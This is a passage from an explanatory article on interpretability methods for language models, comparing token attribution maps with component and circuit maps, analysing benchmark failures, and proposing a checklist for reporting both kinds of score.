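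A method that always found circuits interchangeable would give the same result, so the researchers built a control task with two known routes. A cue at the start determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling neuron layers impaired the memorised answers but not copying.

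They ran the circuit search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule didn't help on the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

If the component map changes between similar prompts while the token map stays the same, redundancy is a likely reason. It is safer to score the components on several similar prompts and keep those that recur before explaining why a token map seems to miss a particular head. If two prompts give different heads, we can test each prompt's heads on the other prompt before concluding that the model works differently on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated each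 connection as one item across all positions, so their results do not show whether different positions have different roles.

### Information at another position

A head that reads from a word's position doesn't necessarily use that word. In the previous section, for instance, a head attended to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. In such cases the component map, split by position, highlights a word with a low token score.

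To test for this, we can keep the word at the suspicious position, change an earlier word, and copy the residual stream at that position from the altered run into the original one. If the answer changes, the position holds information from earlier words that the model uses. If the answer changes only when we replace the word at that position, the head was using that word. If neither change affects the answer, the position may only be absorbing attention, or it may hold something that all the prompts have in common. Repeating the test at each layer shows by which layer the information has arrived.

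### Failures on four benchmarks

Tan and colleagues came across displaced information while explaining wrong answers on standard benchmarks. They used IFEval (following instructions), EvalPlus (writing code), MATH, and GAIA2 (carrying out tasks with simulated apps).

| Benchmark | Model | Wrong answers | Usable | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
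| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |

For each wrong answer, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong. Four other language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, two or more models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

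For the contrast token, the researchers used the model's highest-ranked alternative that led back to a correct answer when substituted. If none of the model's top ten tokens did, they checked the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token to lead by more than 1 logit, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Over two thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures were excluded because they had no valid contrast token. The sample therefore consists of errors that a single token can repair, which are probably easier to explain than most.

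Tan and colleagues then made an AttnLRP token map for each case, along with a graph that shows how credit moves between positions from layer to layer. On IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, the token map alone revealed the problem in most cases. The appendix covers 57 cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, and in 23 of them the token map gave no clue. (The percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases for these benchmarks, so the 57 may be a subset.)

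In a first round of annotation, the token map or the graph explained 18 of 21 failures on IFEval and 12 of 19 on EvalPlus, but only 5 of 16 on MATH. These counts are rough because the two annotators initially put only 47% to 71% of the cases in the same category. After they discussed the definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

The most common problem was that a relevant word received too little credit. In one prompt, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway. Its token map gave the word "commas" no credit for opposing the comma. In Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against the comma.

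The token map was less helpful for a prompt that asked for two product names in double angle brackets. The user also wrote "First repeat the request above word for word" and asked for the answer afterwards. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly and should have continued with "<<". Instead it wrote "First", the word that came after the request in the prompt. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<".

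In the token map, "First" strongly supports the error, while "<<" and "brackets" strongly oppose it. The map shows the conflict but not how "First" won. The graph adds these steps:

1. Up to layer 16, the credit at the positions of "First" and "<<" grows at a similar rate, with opposite signs.
2. At layer 16, the credit at "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute terms and overtakes "First". The increase comes from earlier words, including "brackets such as".
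3. The position of "First" then makes large contributions to the last position in layers 18, 20 and 23, and the position of "<<" does so in layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" add up to more.

About half of the credit at "<<" after layer 16 therefore comes from other words. A head that reads from this position in layer 22 would seem to rely on "<<", while a token map would give part of the same credit to "brackets". The two maps would disagree even if they treated content and routing the same way. The graph only divides credit, so this explanation still needs a test, such as copying the state at "<<" from a prompt without the word "brackets".

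Information also reaches the last position mainly after the early layers. In the 23 cases without a clue in the token map, other words, excluding the opening marker, supplied about 27% of the credit at that position in the early layers and 51% in the middle layers. Displacement is therefore more likely to explain a mismatch in the middle and late layers than in the first few.

Tan and colleagues also scored the same IFEval failures in larger Qwen3 models, most of which gave the right token a higher logit than the wrong one. The instruction's score changed from neutral or slightly in favour of the error to clearly against it. Part of this change is automatic, because AttnLRP's scores roughly follow the logit difference, which had changed sign. The distribution of the change is more informative, because the scores for the instruction, the task description and the answer so far all moved against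 the error in the corrected cases.

### Units that are too large

In the graphs of Tan and colleagues, each position has one score per layer, summed over all dimensions of the stream. If some dimensions support a digit by 3.1 logits and others oppose it by 2.9, the score is only 0.2, and the position looks unimportant. They think this is why so many MATH failures remained unexplained. In one failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4 and continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Explaining this may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, which they leave to future work. A token map may not help much with such errors, because the model can use all the right tokens and still calculate incorrectly.

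A simple test for cancellation is to add the absolute scores of a unit's parts and divide the sum by the absolute value of the unit's own score. In this example, the ratio is 6.0 / 0.2 = 30. If the ratio is close to 1, the parts push in the same direction and splitting the unit will change little. If it is high, we should score the parts separately, for example the positions a head reads from or the individual neurons in a layer. Very small parts have the opposite problem, because each may be redundant on its own though they matter as a group.

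A whole head can also be too large a unit when only some of its connections matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections that all five conditions share. When they kept only these connections in the 1.4B model, accuracy was 14% of what the full circuits achieve. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. The right components can therefore be enough for a task even when the selected connections between them are not.

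Token and component scores may disagree because a head's score combines connections that a token method treats differently. For example, a head might send the same information to one later head's values and to another's queries. A token method that freezes attention counts only the first connection, while the head's total effect includes both. Path patching can measure each connection separately, and the effect through the values is the fair comparison for a frozen-attention token map.

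## Reporting both scores

After tracing a disagreement to its cause, researchers have to report both maps in enough detail for others to check the explanation. There is no accepted standard for doing this. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also calls for common evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

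Conflicting explanations were a problem for practitioners before most of the component methods existed. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The paper proposed better evaluation metrics, which would help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Such metrics help if one explanation is wrong, but if a token map covers only content and a component map also covers routing, both can be right, and readers need to know what each one measures.

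Several groups have proposed parts of a standard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, offer a benchmark for component scores that uses the same prompts, altered prompts and target for every method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, mainly ask researchers to report stability figures routinely. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separately analyse each prompt template, which is a sentence pattern that researchers fill with different words.

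Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to say whether a claim is causal, what assumptions it needs, and how the conclusion would change if those assumptions were false. They also want authors to test at least one assumption. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Their audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what the main texts contained.

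None of these proposals covers both a token map and a component map of the same prompt. The checklist below combines the proposals and adds what they leave out. "Proposal" in the last column means that published results show at most that the choice affects the scores, and that nobody has tested whether reporting it this way helps readers.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact logit, logit difference or probability, the same for both maps | Zhang and Nanda; Mueller and colleagues |
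| Reference | What replaces a removed item, with any altered prompt in full | Mueller and colleagues |
| Unit and aggregation | Token or word, head at one position or all, signed sum or norm, scaling, excluded tokens | Proposal |
| Attention and gates | Frozen, credited or recomputed, for each map | Proposal |
| Reach | Direct contribution or total effect | Proposal |
| Content weight | Results for several values, varying heads and neurons separately | Proposal, after the sweeps of Jantsch and colleagues |
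| Negative scores | Signed values, and whether the ranking uses sign or size | Mueller and colleagues |
| Random baseline | The same test on random rankings, with several seeds | Mueller and colleagues |
| Intervention test | Disruption and recovery for both maps, with one reference | Proposal, after Jantsch and colleagues |
| Stability | Variation over resampled prompts, templates and seeds | Méloux and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
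| Agreement | Correlation over all items and over those with an effect, plus top-k overlap | Jantsch and colleagues for components; proposal for tokens |
| Assumptions | What must hold for a causal claim, and a test of at least one | Lin and Liu |

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They recommend minimal requirements like MIAME, a biology standard that lists what researchers must report about experiments on gene activity. A complete list of settings lets readers compare two maps, but doesn't make either correct.

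### One test for both maps

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows why a report should state the reference. They measured how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference and averaged the gap over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. For repeated names in GPT-2 small, attribution patching on connections scored 0.03 when the replacement values came from an altered prompt and 0.29 when they were averages. A random ranking scored 0.75. The test also used altered prompts, so part of the difference comes from using the same kind of reference for the importance scores and the test.

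A fair comparison should use the same replacement for both maps in the test, and preferably in the scores too. Jantsch and colleagues zero both tokens and components. We could instead take both replacements from one altered prompt.

The resulting curves still don't share a scale, because a prompt may have fifteen tokens while the model has hundreds of thousands of components. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP's total at a content weight of 0.5 exceeds that of a random ranking by 19.5 points for tokens and 115.7 for components. Component recovery can rise far above 100, so the larger margin doesn't mean the component map is six times better, and each map needs its own random baseline.

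Comparing with a random baseline also reveals methods that look reasonable but fail. On repeated names, Information Flow Routes did worse than random in two of the benchmark's four models. It scored 0.83 against random's 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.75 against 0.69 in Gemma 2 2B, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues averaged over three random seeds.

How to treat negative scores depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3, and leaving out the heads that suppress the answer raises it to 4. The circuit without those heads is better if the aim is to find components that support the answer, but it is off by a third if the aim is to reproduce the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics, and the increase improves the result on one and worsens it on the other. The same choice applies to token maps, because a word that opposes the answer belongs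 at the bottom of a ranking by support for the answer and near the top of a ranking by influence on the model's output.

A researcher who tries ten content weights and reports only the best result will make the method look better than it is. It is safer to show the whole curve, mark the balanced value of 0.5, and choose any other setting on separate prompts.

### Stability over prompts and settings

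Activation patching gives an exact component score for one prompt and one altered prompt. The score becomes uncertain when we generalise it to other prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation over prompts was often about half the mean. So if a connection's average effect is 2 logits, its effect on a particular prompt will often differ from that by about 1 logit. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

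They then tested whole circuits using EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap was 79% with newly generated data and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

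Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own circuits average well below 0.8.

Method settings mattered even more in some cases. For repeated names in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the typical circuit. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlap may therefore reflect poor circuits more than several good explanations of the same behaviour. Reports should give the circuit's size and accuracy alongside any overlap figure.

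The result for paraphrases seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates activate different circuits. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase their agreement prompts, so their average leaves out this task. They also compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

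Reports should therefore give the results for each template before any overall average. Wu and colleagues go further, concluding that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because nobody can test every possible phrasing.

Part of the instability comes from the scoring method, and better methods can reduce it. EAP-IG averages the gradient over equal steps between the altered and the original prompt. Suppose there are two steps, with a gradient of 4 in the first and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 1 only in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, even though the gradient was 0 when the activation rose. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step, which here gives 0. On resampled data, the circuits their method found overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*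 (2025), which covers a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, also reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable contributions.

Normalised scores can also vary simply because the full model's effect, which is the denominator, is small on some prompts. If a circuit misses that effect by 0.3 logits, the relative error is 10% when the effect is 3 logits and 150% when it is 0.2. Wu and colleagues trace many of the extreme scores on single prompts to small denominators. Reporting the raw logits next to the normalised score lets readers recognise these cases.

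Token maps are harder to resample because new prompts contain new tokens. In template prompts, researchers can average scores by role, such as "second mention of the repeated name". A proposed alternative for ordinary text, which has no fixed roles, is to show how often the same words rank highest when the unscored parts of the prompt change.

### Measuring agreement

A single correlation can make agreement look much weaker or stronger than it is. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching over all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a rank correlation of 0.39. Among the heads with a real causal effect, it was 0.905. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. The ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to large scores, was 0.80.

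A report should include both rank correlations, the threshold for "a real effect", and the number of items above it. Choosing the threshold after seeing the correlations would make the second correlation hard to trust.

The two methods also shared 70% of their top 20 heads, compared with about 2% expected by chance. For the top 5 of 15 tokens, chance gives 33%, so overlap figures for tokens and heads aren't comparable without their baselines. The figures also depend on the definition of overlap, since 14 shared heads are 70% of each top 20 but only 54% of the 26 heads that appear in either list. Méloux and colleagues use the second definition.

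These figures compare two scores for the same heads, but a token map and a head map score different things. We can correlate the two maps only after converting the head map into a ranking of positions, as in the previous section. Even then, low agreement may mean only that information moved to another position.

### One balanced score or two separate ones

Jantsch and colleagues recommend a content weight of 0.5 for both tokens and components. Using one balanced score makes the maps easy to compare, because the same rules produce both, and leaves researchers fewer settings to adjust until the maps agree.

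In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues strengthen the case for common rules by showing that token and component methods use the same three techniques: removal, gradients and linear approximation. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the effects of removing words, and COAR, a component method, does the same with parts of the model. Both kinds of method also use the same tests and have the same problems, such as heavy computation and results that change from run to run. Using unrelated methods for the two maps therefore introduces differences that don't come from the model.

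A balanced score can hide content and routing effects when they cancel. Suppose a repeated name adds 3 logits to its own prediction by being copied, and subtracts 3 by turning later attention away from itself. Its combined score is 0, the same as an irrelevant comma's. Separate scores of +3 and −3 would show the conflict.

But separate scores are harder to read, because each item now has two numbers. They are also harder to validate, because removing a token removes both its content and its influence on routing, so the disruption test can't check either score alone. Joint effects and neuron gates also don't divide cleanly between the two scores.

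Shared techniques don't justify reporting only one score. Zhang and colleagues describe the types of attribution as complementary. For example, a token map may show no reliance on a sensitive word while a component map reveals neurons that encode a bias. They call for research into when the types support or contradict each other. They also present the opposing view that each field benefits from developing separately, because it is natural to compare token methods with models built to be interpretable, and component methods with techniques for shrinking a model.

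A third option, which keeps some of the advantages of both, is to remove each item twice, once with all attention weights fixed at their original values and once with attention free to change. In the toy example from the first section, the cue and the earlier head would each score 0 with attention fixed and 1.6 with it free, while token A and the reading head would each score 3.6 both times.

Both scores come from real interventions, and both apply to tokens and heads in the same way. The difference between them covers every effect that requires attention to change, including joint effects with content. It doesn't separate the two jobs of a neuron's gate, and redundancy can still hide an important item. The procedure also needs two runs per item, so for large models it suits only the highest-scoring items on each map. The procedure is still a proposal, and the balanced score remains the practical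 choice for a first map of every component.

### Wording that matches the evidence

Three common phrases make different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The pairings below are proposals, too.

| Wording | Evidence required | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| "carries the answer" | Replacing the item's content changes the target while attention stays fixed | A high attention weight |
| "steers attention to the answer" | Changing the item moves a later head's attention, and holding that attention fixed removes most of the effect | A total effect larger than the direct contribution |
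| "is needed for the answer" | Removing the item makes the model fail on several prompts, with a stated reference | A high rank in a gradient map |

If the model fails only when several heads are removed together, the accurate wording is "needed as a group". If a researcher has only a ranking, the sentence should name the method, as in "AttnLRP ranks this word first".

Lin and Liu summarise a related problem as "Validation is not identification". A good disruption or recovery score shows what happened when researchers intervened, but not why. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to represent a feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. A direction at right angles to the first produced the same change, so the first result alone would not justify claiming that the model uses that particular direction to carry the answer.

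Activation patching also assumes that the patch doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive. Backup heads violate this assumption, so a small effect from removing one head is weak evidence that the head isn't needed.

### A sample report

Our example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Much of the report uses published figures, from Chen and colleagues for tokens and from Wang and colleagues for heads. These figures are averages over many similar prompts, not measurements of this one.

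| Item | Token map | Head map |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Logit of "John" minus logit of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" (3.56 on average) |
| Reference | Matched prompts without a repeated name, for comparison only | Same structure with three unrelated names |
| Unit | One token, as a percentage of all positive credit | One head, as a change in the logit difference |
| Attention | Frozen in LRP; Unpack credits queries and keys | Free to respond after the tested connection |
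| Reach | All paths the method credits | Direct path, and paths into later queries |
| Main result | Second "John": 26.2 with LRP, 7.3 with Unpack | Name movers act directly, S-inhibition heads through the name movers' queries |
| Opposing effects | Suppression visible only against the matched prompts | Two negative name movers lower the answer's logit |
| Content-weight sweep | To be added | To be added |
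| Disruption, recovery and random baseline | To be added, with a shared reference | To be added, with a shared reference |
| Resampling and templates | To be added | To be added |
| Agreement | To be added, by position | To be added, by position |

The targets have opposite signs, so a reader must reverse one map before comparing them. After that, the conclusion could read as follows:

> The name movers write the answer to the output. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention to "Mary" and, as a group, are needed for the answer, because replacing their outputs with averages lowers the isolated circuit's logit difference from 3.10 to 0.24. The name movers are not needed in this sense, because the logit difference is still 2.11 when their outputs are replaced with averages. The second "John" seems to support its own name when attention is frozen, but most of this support disappears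 when the token score includes routing, which fits the suppression found in the heads.

The last sentence uses "fits" because the two token methods differ in more than how they treat attention. We could test the explanation directly by replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name, once with the name movers' attention held fixed and once with it free to change. If routing is the cause, the swap should lower Mary's lead over John much more when the attention is free to change.
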